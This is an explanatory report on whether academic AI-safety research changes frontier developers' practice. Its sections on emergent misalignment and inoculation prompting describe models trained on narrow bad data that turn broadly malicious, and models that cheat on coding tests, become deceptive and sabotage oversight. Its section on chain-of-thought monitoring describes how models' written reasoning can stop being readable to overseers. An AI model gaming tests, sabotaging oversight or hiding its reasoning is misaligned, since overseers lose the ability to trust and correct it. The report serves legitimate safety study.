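Someone who finds a security flaw in a commercial program can report it to the vendor alone or publish it as well. Publication lets users protect themselves and embarrasses the vendor, but it also informs attackers, possibly before a patch exists. A common compromise is to give the vendor a protected period to prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long acted as the go-between. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, presents an economic model of how long the protected period should be.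 A planner acting for the public sets the period, and the vendor responds. The length of the period affects both the quality of the patch and how soon the vendor releases it.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used real cases to estimate the effect on patching speed. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

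Data like these require survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. A simple average of repair times would be misleading because it would leave out flaws that were still unpatched when the records ended. Survival analysis instead estimates the chance that a flaw that is still open will be patched in the next short interval. Researchers can then compare this chance for published and unpublished flaws, allowing for other differences such as severity. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) used the same method on data from two government sources and vendors' own websites.

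Arora and colleagues found that publicly disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to issue a patch on any given day, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For example, a vendor with a 1% daily chance of patching an undisclosed flaw would patch about 26% of such flaws within 30 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.37%, the vendor would patch about 51% in the same period.

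Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors took longer to patch flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because CERT/CC communicated better with vendors, and because vendors valued its analysis of each flaw. A university centre that companies already trusted may therefore have sped up repairs in a way that publicity alone did not.

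However, the result depends on the statistical adjustments. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, published an unadjusted plot of how long flaws in the same data stayed open, which appeared to contradict the idea that publication speeds up repair. One possible explanation is that vendors who patch within the protected period never face publication without a patch. Flaws published before a repair would then disproportionately belong to slow vendors or be hard to fix, making it look as if publication caused delay. A survival model can allow for this by counting a flaw as private until the day it becomes public, but it can correct only for differences in the records. The estimate of 137% is too high if researchers publish sooner when they expect a vendor to respond, and too low if they publish sooner when they expect it to stall.

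Even so, this is stronger evidence about public pressure than the audits provide, because it compares many published and unpublished flaws over the same years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because vendors already had a routine for issuing patches and publication put their customers in immediate danger. An AI developer may not know how to remove a dangerous tendency from its model, and the people at risk may not be its customers.

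### When public pressure works

Companies responded best when outsiders could measure a fault and later check whether it had been fixed, as they could with error rates in face-analysis products and unpatched security flaws. Researchers can check some faults in frontier models the same way, for example by counting how often a released model gives dangerous help, reporting the figure and counting again after the next release. But nobody can put a comparable number on the chance that a future model will escape its developer's control, and a company can dispute any proxy for it, as Amazon disputed whether the auditors had measured the right thing.

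The burden a remedy places on a company seems to matter just as much. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all released better versions within months, so the changes fitted into normal product development. The companies in the Index were also selective about what they disclosed. Stating that no human labour went into the training data carried little risk for them. They disclosed far less about where the data came from, and scored poorly on that subject in all three editions. A list of sources could help authors and publishers bring copyright claims, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A remedy that delays a release by months would also be a heavy burden for a frontier developer afraid of its rivals.

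Naming a company probably helps because the company can no longer assume that the problem lies elsewhere. If a paper reports that "language models" share a weakness, each developer can still believe that its own next model will be different. Naming also gives customers and journalists someone to ask. The evidence that naming helps is the gap between the companies that *Gender Shades* named and the two that it did not, though the starting points of those two are uncertain.

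Repeating a measurement shows everyone which companies have acted and gives companies a reason to act before the next one. But the pressure does not last indefinitely. By its third edition, the Index was well known and included every leading American developer, yet participation had more than halved. A company that has seen a rival score badly without losing customers may well conclude that it can do the same.

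These conditions come from a handful of cases that differ in many other ways, so they are only a reasonable guess. Researchers could properly test the effect of naming developers at modest expense. They would measure every developer's models, publish the results for a randomly chosen half of the developers, and measure all the models again some months later. Because there are few frontier developers, researchers would have to include smaller companies or run the experiment on many separate faults. They would also have to choose faults that are safe to leave unpublished for a while.

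### Improving the score without fixing the problem

Critics of audits and scorecards object that a company under pressure will fix what the researchers measure and leave the underlying problem alone. A face-analysis company could train its product on photographs like those in the benchmark and gain little accuracy on the blurred or badly lit pictures its customers submit. A software vendor could rush out a poor patch, which would add as much to the patch count as a good one. In the Index, a company earns points for describing its practices, even if those practices are bad.

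The problem can also extend beyond what the test covers. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that Buolamwini herself argued that even accurate face-analysis technology could be abused. Amazon said the police should accept only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%, but one sheriff's office that used the product said it set no threshold. A perfect benchmark score would not have changed how that office used the software. A company might even sell more face-analysis software to the police once it could show that error rates had fallen, which would be a form of risk compensation.

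The objection is weaker where the score measures the harm almost directly. If a product mistakes fewer women for men, those women are better off whatever the company's motive. For other faults, researchers can change the test to make it harder for companies to raise the score without fixing the fault. The Index's team did this in 2025 by demanding more useful answers, but the change made it difficult to tell how much the companies had changed since the year before. Keeping some questions fixed and replacing the rest preserves part of the comparison. With AI products, auditors can also keep a fixed set of test questions or photographs secret so that companies cannot train on them. This works less well when the product runs on the company's own computers, because the company receives the secret material as soon as the auditor submits it.

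## Research findings traced into company practice

Audits and scorecards can show that companies changed after a publication, but they show little about how the results reached the people who made the change. Political scientists study such paths with process tracing, in which they take a single case, list the steps that must have happened if the supposed cause was the real one, and look for evidence of each. For frontier AI, that means following one finding from the paper to a company's researchers, then to the people who train and release its models.

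### Four checks on a claim of influence

Some kinds of evidence prove more than others. *Understanding process tracing*, a page on the evaluation methods website BetterEvaluation, introduces a 2011 article in which the political scientist David Collier sorted evidence into four tests. According to the page, failing a "hoop test" rules a claim out, but passing only keeps it under consideration. Finding a "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, while not finding one only weakens it. Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the rest is rare.

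For research findings, four checks do most of the work.

A paper cannot cause a change that a company made before anyone there knew of the result, so timing is a hoop test that any claim of influence must pass. Publication dates are only a rough guide, since researchers circulate drafts and companies may use a method for months before they announce it.

When a company cites a finding, someone there knew of it. But the staff who write papers are not always the ones who train the released models, so a citation in a research paper is weaker evidence of changed practice than one in a system card.

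A company's new practice is more likely to have come from a paper if it matches the finding in detail. A company could have many reasons to test more after a paper recommends more testing, but if it adopts an unusual procedure under the name its inventors gave it, coincidence is unlikely.

The hardest check is whether the company would have found the result alone. It helps to ask whether the company was already working on the problem and whether several groups reached the same result at once. Companies do discover things that outsiders could not, and Anthropic described an example in May 2026. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all the exercises that taught the model to avoid harm were plain chats without software tools. Adding tools to the exercises, even ones the request did not call for, substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the model acted as an agent. University researchers were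 not in a position to notice the gap because outsiders do not see the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors, in a project led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, reported that training a model to behave badly in one narrow subject can make it behave badly in many others. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The team called this emergent misalignment. The broad misalignment did not appear in a control experiment in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes.

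Four months later, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the effect and showed that it was not limited to code. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a user who needs money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After training on bad car maintenance advice, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

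Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the training that caused the misalignment, and adjusted each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. One of these, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. After the training on insecure code, further training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to zero.

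Betley's paper easily passes the checks on timing and citation. OpenAI published later, credited Betley's team with the discovery, and used the team's test questions and the team's name for the effect. But OpenAI's practice has to match as well as its research, and the evidence does not extend that far. The company proposed watching such features during training as an early-warning system, but did not say that it had built one for the models it sells. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* finds that the bad training also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can repair the model. In another later experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a realistic training run, and the model improved on dozens of tests of honesty and safety. Neither result shows what OpenAI does when it trains a model for release.

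OpenAI may have had a sound reason not to change its training, because the effect was weaker when the data was more realistic. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the retrained model had become slightly incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

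OpenAI might have found emergent misalignment on its own, since it had the model and the staff, but Wang and colleagues call the phenomenon surprising, which suggests that nobody there was looking for it. The company built on the finding within months, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts for a company that employs many experts in the field. The finding itself came partly from company research. Betley's team adapted its insecure code from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and ran its main experiments on OpenAI's model. University researchers have since built on OpenAI's results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn found comparable features in four openly available models and linked them to stories about villains and domination in web text.

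Betley's paper very probably changed what OpenAI studies, but OpenAI's publications on the subject do not show that it changed how the company trains or releases models.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reached production, according to the company that uses it. The method is for training data that teaches something useful and something harmful at once. For example, programming answers might cheat on their tests by writing in the expected result instead of computing it. A model trained on them learns to program, but also to cheat. With inoculation prompting, engineers give each training example an instruction that asks for the cheating. They leave the instruction out when people use the model, and the model then cheats much less.

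The likely explanation is that a training example changes a model only to the extent that it differs from what the model would have done anyway. A model instructed to cheat is already inclined to do so, so an example of cheating does less to make it cheat in general.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a harmless case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. They also found that training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented emergent misalignment on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

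A second study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on four other problems, including cheating on code and agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers trained one small model entirely on cheating solutions, and with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct programs than before training. The method can be sensitive to wording. Telling a model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were correct made the instruction much less effective.

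Tan worked at University College London, and his co-authors at the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and the UK's AI Security Institute. Wichers and Ebtekar did their study in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with co-authors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Both papers came out on the same day in October 2025. A forum post announcing them, *Inoculation prompting*, explains that the groups learned of each other's work too late to merge it. They coordinated the release and agreed on the name Tan's group had proposed.

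A month later Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The paper reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's own programming exercises became misaligned in other ways too, and that inoculation prompting prevented most of this. Anthropic said it had started using the method in training Claude. Outsiders cannot check how widely Anthropic uses it or how much it affects the released models.

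The match in detail is as strong as any evidence of influence in these five cases, because asking a model to misbehave so that it will behave is an odd method, and Anthropic uses it under the name that Tan's group chose. The case for university influence is weaker, however, because a team in Anthropic's own programme had the method before either paper came out, so the company would have had it without Tan's. Betley's control experiment has a better claim to priority, because a harmless reason for the insecure code had already prevented misalignment there. Tan and colleagues explain that result as a form of inoculation. The forum post lists it as closely related work, but does not say that either group started from it.

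Tan's group provided an independent test, and its results do not entirely agree with those of Wichers and colleagues. In one of Tan's experiments, half the data was insecure code that followed a trigger and half was sound code. Only instructions that mentioned a trigger worked well, and one that simply described the model as malicious did little. Wichers and colleagues used a single instruction to cheat on data that was half cheating and half correct solutions, and it worked. A company that trains on mixed data needs to know which result applies to its data.

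It is also uncertain how much the method lowers risk. Wichers and colleagues warn that engineers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance, that the method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions could still bring out the misalignment in inoculated models. The conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* replaced "suppress" with "reduce" in the subtitle's claim about unwanted traits. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a particular context triggers it. A developer that tested its model only in ordinary contexts could then overestimate its safety.

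This is a documented change in practice, and academics contributed to it. It probably did not depend on them.

### Keeping models' written reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) describes this as a new opportunity for safety, but a fragile one, because new training methods could make the reasoning less informative, or new designs could let models reason without words.

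Of the paper's 41 authors, 26 gave a company as their affiliation. Eleven came from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, one each from Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic, and none from xAI. Six worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and seven at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. Only two listed a university: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Owain Evans of Truthful AI and the University of California, Berkeley.

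*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety (2025)* recommended that developers measure how well others can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider readability when making training decisions. Readability was hard to measure, and in October 2025 *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* proposed two inexpensive measures. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Any capable language model can score both using a prompt included in the paper.

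By late 2026, OpenAI had said that its automated graders are not given the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers. This fits the paper's aims, because rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well.

But OpenAI already had the idea before the joint paper. When it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the company said that using the chain of thought for monitoring meant not training it to follow company policies or please users. In June 2025, a month before the paper, OpenAI wrote that inspecting chains of thought was useful but might not remain so. The claim that the paper caused this practice therefore fails the check on timing, and OpenAI had evidently reached the idea on its own. A citation of the paper would also be weak evidence of outside influence,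 because OpenAI's own staff helped write it.

The paper may have made it harder for a company to give up readable reasoning quietly, because senior people from several companies have now publicly called it worth keeping. It might also have persuaded a developer that had not thought about the matter. Good evidence of such influence would be that a company let its graders see the reasoning before July 2025 and stopped afterwards.

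OpenAI has since reported that the readability of the reasoning declined in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The joint paper had asked for such results to be published, and this one gives outsiders a warning they could not have produced themselves. However, the loss of readability that the paper warned about has begun at a company that follows at least one of the practices it favoured, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may be necessary to preserve readability, but it was evidently not sufficient. On the evidence so far, the paper stated a norm that some of its signatories already followed, and it is hard to credit it with a change in training.

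### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but a computer can detect. In January 2023 Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a method from the University of Maryland. A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, the method uses the preceding text to pick a random share of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose one of them. Somebody who knows the rule can later count the green tokens and compute

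z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green each time. Suppose that γ is one half and the text has 200 tokens. A person who knew nothing of the rule would use about 100 green tokens. If there are 140, z is about 5.7, and chance would produce such a text less than once in ten million. The test works without access to the model.

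Google watermarks the text its Gemini models write with a tool called SynthID-Text. In October 2024 it described the method in *Nature* and released the code. In a live trial with about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked text about equally. Google's paper cites the Maryland paper, which came out well before it, but the two methods are only partly alike. Both make random choices that depend on the preceding text and then apply a statistical test, but Google's picks each token through a kind of knockout tournament among candidates. Google had introduced a watermark for images in August 2023 and had its own reasons to extend it to text. The Maryland paper probably helped, but Google might well have developed a text watermark without it.

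OpenAI had a watermark even earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work at the company and came up with the method as an employee. He described it in a talk that November, two months before the Maryland paper, so that paper cannot have given OpenAI the idea.

OpenAI never released its watermarking tool. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that the company's own tests had found it 99.9% effective on long enough texts. The newspaper also reported a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the product less if it marked their text and a rival's did not. OpenAI gave other reasons in public, saying that determined people could get round the watermark and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections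 are serious, but the survey suggests that OpenAI feared losing users to rivals. A better paper from Maryland would not have removed that fear, because OpenAI already had a method that it considered accurate.

A law that binds every company can remove the competitive disadvantage of marking AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video, as far as this is technically feasible. This duty was originally set to begin in August 2026. The Act does not prescribe a particular watermark. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. University research on watermarking may matter more under the European rule, because a company cannot easily call watermarking infeasible when academics have published one technique and a competitor uses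 another.

### Tests built at universities

Developers have adopted academic tests more openly than any academic method. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. GPQA, from New York University in the same year, has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Cybench, from Stanford University in 2024, has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Companies report scores on such tests when they launch a model, and some also use them in safety assessments. In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI used a version of SWE-bench to judge how well the model could work on its own, and Anthropic has used Cybench to judge how dangerous its models' hacking skills are.

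Three of the checks are easy to apply. The tests came before the company practice, the companies name them, and a score on SWE-bench can hardly come from anything but SWE-bench. Companies would have measured programming ability without Princeton's test, since OpenAI had published its own coding test in 2021. But a rival's private test would not have given them a score that everyone accepted. Outsiders can also run a public test. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new run of current models by the test's maintainers because the scores did not come from the models' developers.

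OpenAI abandoned its version of the test, SWE-bench Verified, four days after that post. It had created this version in August 2024, when software engineers checked 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

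Some of the faulty problems had tests that required details missing from the task description. One rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named. Other problems had tests for additional functions that the description left out. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the set. If all the others were sound, a model that failed every faulty problem could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that score.

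A model can pass a faulty problem if it has seen the answer, and OpenAI found signs of this too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which contained the missing detail. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem texts word for word. The problems came from public code that many developers use for training, so a rising score could mean that a model had seen more of the answers.

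OpenAI's timing is somewhat suspicious, because Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and its own model was among those that had seen answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but after a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were also broken.

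These tests influence work on capability more than work on safety. OpenAI argues that accurate measurements matter for decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its "High" and "Critical" thresholds, and a faulty test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. But companies also use the scores to advertise their products, and engineers use them as targets. Willison calls SWE-bench one of the tests that companies "love to list" in their announcements, and companies do not usually promote their safeguards that way. GPQA was meant to provide questions on which experts know more than other people, so that researchers could study how humans might supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but it became best known as a measure of how clever a model is. Cybench bears most directly on safety, but only where a high score obliges the company to strengthen its protections,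 and the academics who write a test do not control whether it does.

### The papers nobody traces

All five cases can be traced partly because they are well known, which creates a risk of selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that are unlike the rest. If academics published 1,000 papers on AI safety and companies adopted methods from five, a researcher who studied only those five would see influence every time, although 99.5% of the papers had none. The researcher also couldn't tell what made the five succeed. Inoculation prompting is easy to implement and needs no new data, which may explain why companies adopted it, but testing that explanation requires counting the equally easy methods that companies ignored.

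Companies seldom announce that they read a paper and did nothing. They may also have tried a paper's method and dropped it because it made the model worse, but an outsider cannot distinguish this from never having read the paper. OpenAI's watermark is unusual because a newspaper found out that the company had decided not to use it.

A better design would choose papers before anyone knows whether companies used them. Researchers could take every paper on one safety problem from a single year's conferences, then search later system cards and company papers for each method. They could then calculate how often companies adopted the methods, and compare those adopted with similar ones that were not. Researchers could also list every safeguard in a system card and trace each one to its origin. This would include safeguards that came from in-house work, such as Anthropic's discovery about tools,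 and are missing from accounts of academic success.

Either design would still miss influence that nobody records. An engineer may remember an idea from a paper without remembering the paper, and AI systems that do research could make this more common. When Anthropic had AI agents propose fixes for failures in its models, the agents mostly settled on methods from the research literature and then improved them. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique of training the model on its own honest answers. If developers come to rely on such agents, a published method could enter a company's training without any employee having read the paper.

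## Publication counts, funding and access to models

Publication counts avoid the selection bias of traced cases because they include thousands of papers, even those that companies ignored. They show who does the research and whose work gets noticed, but not whether companies use the results. Interviews and the terms on which companies give outsiders access provide some of that information.

### Who publishes and who gets cited

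For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, including the safety of products already in use.

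AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit for each one. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets half a paper and 50 citations. For all the generative AI papers, this gives:

company citations per paper = 119,845 / 1,527 ≈ 78

university citations per paper = 78,858 / 3,578 ≈ 22

The companies wrote 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind alone received 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. Company papers were still much more likely to be among the most cited 1% after Strauss and colleagues controlled for topic, so the choice of subject does not explain the gap.

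A few famous papers have a large effect on these averages. The data left out about 13,000 citations to a 2022 paper in which OpenAI described how it trained models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's average from about 280 citations per paper to about 480, and the average for all five companies from 78 to 87. Part of the gap between companies and universities may also come from selection, because companies can hold back minor results, while the university figures include papers that students wrote mainly to finish a degree.

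In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Only Google DeepMind also had more papers than any university.

Citations measure attention to a paper, not whether companies use its findings. Academics can cite one another without any company changing what it does, and an engineer who uses a university method in a training run may never write a paper that cites it. Company papers also attract citations because they describe products that thousands of researchers use. The gap between 78 and 22 is therefore compatible with companies using a great deal of university research or almost none.

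More recent data show a similar pattern. Among 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, frontier developers had contributed to 36% of the works with known affiliations, but to 52% of the highly cited ones, based on citation counts from August 2026. The sample came from annual reviews of technical safety research, so it provides little evidence about work on bias or misinformation.

### Topics that companies leave to others

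Universities and nonprofits can contribute most on topics that companies have little reason to study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked for such topics in the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
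| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs of behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (models given a fault on purpose, for study) | 1 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 |
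| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

A low count may only mean that companies keep the work private, so Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each topic would help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots much better at answering questions, although researchers first developed it as a safety technique.

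They did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much for three topics with few or no papers: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They concluded that research on these topics might progress slowly without work or money from academics, governments and philanthropists. Control of misaligned models had no papers either, but they left it off this list.

One of these concerns has since proved justified. The message board that OpenAI's agents shared before the attack on Hugging Face allowed the sort of interaction on which the three companies had published nothing. The forecast for model organisms looks too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained faulty models to study them for their 2025 papers on emergent misalignment, and OpenAI's paper followed a discovery by Betley's team outside the company. A striking result from outsiders can apparently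 make a neglected topic attractive to a developer.

Strauss and colleagues also found a gap in research on what happens after models are released. They searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight risky subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. Universities had 16 on persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, and the companies had 6. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result.

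The report attributes this mainly to commercial incentives, and also to a belief among safety researchers that the greatest dangers lie in the model itself. Commercial incentives cannot fully explain it, because universities did only slightly more of this research in proportion to their output. Academics also lack the data, because companies rarely share their records of what users asked, how the model replied and what went wrong.

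### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Frontier developers often argue that serious safety research requires the most capable models. If they are right, academics without access to those models can contribute little.

The analysis of 521 papers and posts tested this claim by using a language model to classify whether each work's central result depended on frontier models. The analyst checked the method against manual classifications. Of the 477 works that could be scored, 307 (64%) established their result with older or smaller models, or with no model at all. Another 157 (33%) benefited from stronger models but could have shown the main effect without them. Only 13 (3%) needed frontier models, and the share was only 6% even among works with authors at frontier developers.

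The need for strong models varied by subject. Theory required no frontier models, and 87% of the interpretability research was done without strong models. Tests of what models can do usually benefited from stronger ones. Highly cited work was also more dependent on strong models, with 7% requiring frontier models.

These figures probably understate the value of access. A researcher who needs a frontier model and cannot get one does not write the paper, so the study never enters the record. The judgements also concern whether a result was possible, while a developer may want to know whether it holds for its own newest model. Betley's team, for instance, ran its main experiments on GPT-4o, which made the finding hard for OpenAI to dismiss. Still, the record shows that academics without frontier access can do useful safety research.

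### Safety research that stays unpublished

Outsiders can only build on the company research they can read. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post by a participant in the MATS training programme, gathers what is known about the research companies don't publish. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. But Leo Gao, who still worked at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on such risks, though he added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.

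The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI and required authors to convince several colleagues before publishing. Two Anthropic researchers told the post's author that staff were largely free to publish. One said the company's policy was to release safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not release everything.

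A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that the review process affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never come out. When people avoid a project for this reason, there is no unpublished paper to find.

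These accounts make it very likely that companies withhold some safety research, because they come from several companies and some come from people with no obvious grievance. They are much weaker evidence of how much companies withhold or why, because most are recollections by a few people, some of them anonymous. Companies may also have innocent reasons for not publishing: writing a good paper takes time, a description of how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and published accounts of bad behaviour may end up in the training data of later models.

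Strauss and colleagues saw signs of a general decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. Secrecy could have caused that fall, but the laboratory was also moving its staff from pure research to Gemini products. An auditor who could compare a company's internal list of safety projects with its publications would learn far more than outsiders can from counting papers.

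If companies hold back important safety methods, universities may waste years rediscovering them. Academics may also neglect a problem because they assume companies are already solving it.

### Money and other kinds of dependence

University researchers can act as independent critics only if they can upset the companies without serious consequences for themselves. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They looked at AI faculty at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could determine, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The share was 58% among those who worked on AI ethics.

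These figures show that financial ties were common but do not show that the ties changed anyone's conclusions. Showing bias would require comparing funded and unfunded researchers who studied the same question. The figures also predate the boom in generative AI and cover only four universities, all unusually attractive to industry.

Newer evidence is more about the cost of research than about faculty funding. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic who abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a large grant. Another participant put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Researchers without large budgets therefore have a reason to choose computational work, although experiments with real users may be the only way to measure some harms. Public grants are hard to win. The US National Science Foundation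 generally funds fewer than 30% of applications, according to *Bridging Boundaries* (2025), a guide to collaboration on online safety.

Chesterman and Loy note that participation in the leading AI conferences now correlates closely with access to specialised hardware and large amounts of computing power. Universities without these resources, especially in poorer countries, often work with free or outdated versions of models. A company can therefore influence what academics study without giving them money, by offering computing credits or early access to a model.

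Nonprofits avoid some of this dependence but may depend on their donors instead. Few government agencies fund AI alignment research, so many safety organisations rely on a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI between January 2024 and the publication of an article in Transformer, a magazine it also funds. Critics in the article worry that donors and researchers who live and work together will overlook the same things.

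The best argument for accepting dependence on companies is that partnership provides things money cannot easily buy. Companies have data on millions of users, employ many of the best researchers, and decide whether a method reaches a product. *Bridging Boundaries* observes that company researchers spend most of their time on work for colleagues that leads to concrete changes, such as new features. Anthropic, for example, used inoculation prompting in Claude's training after a team in its own fellowship programme helped develop the method.

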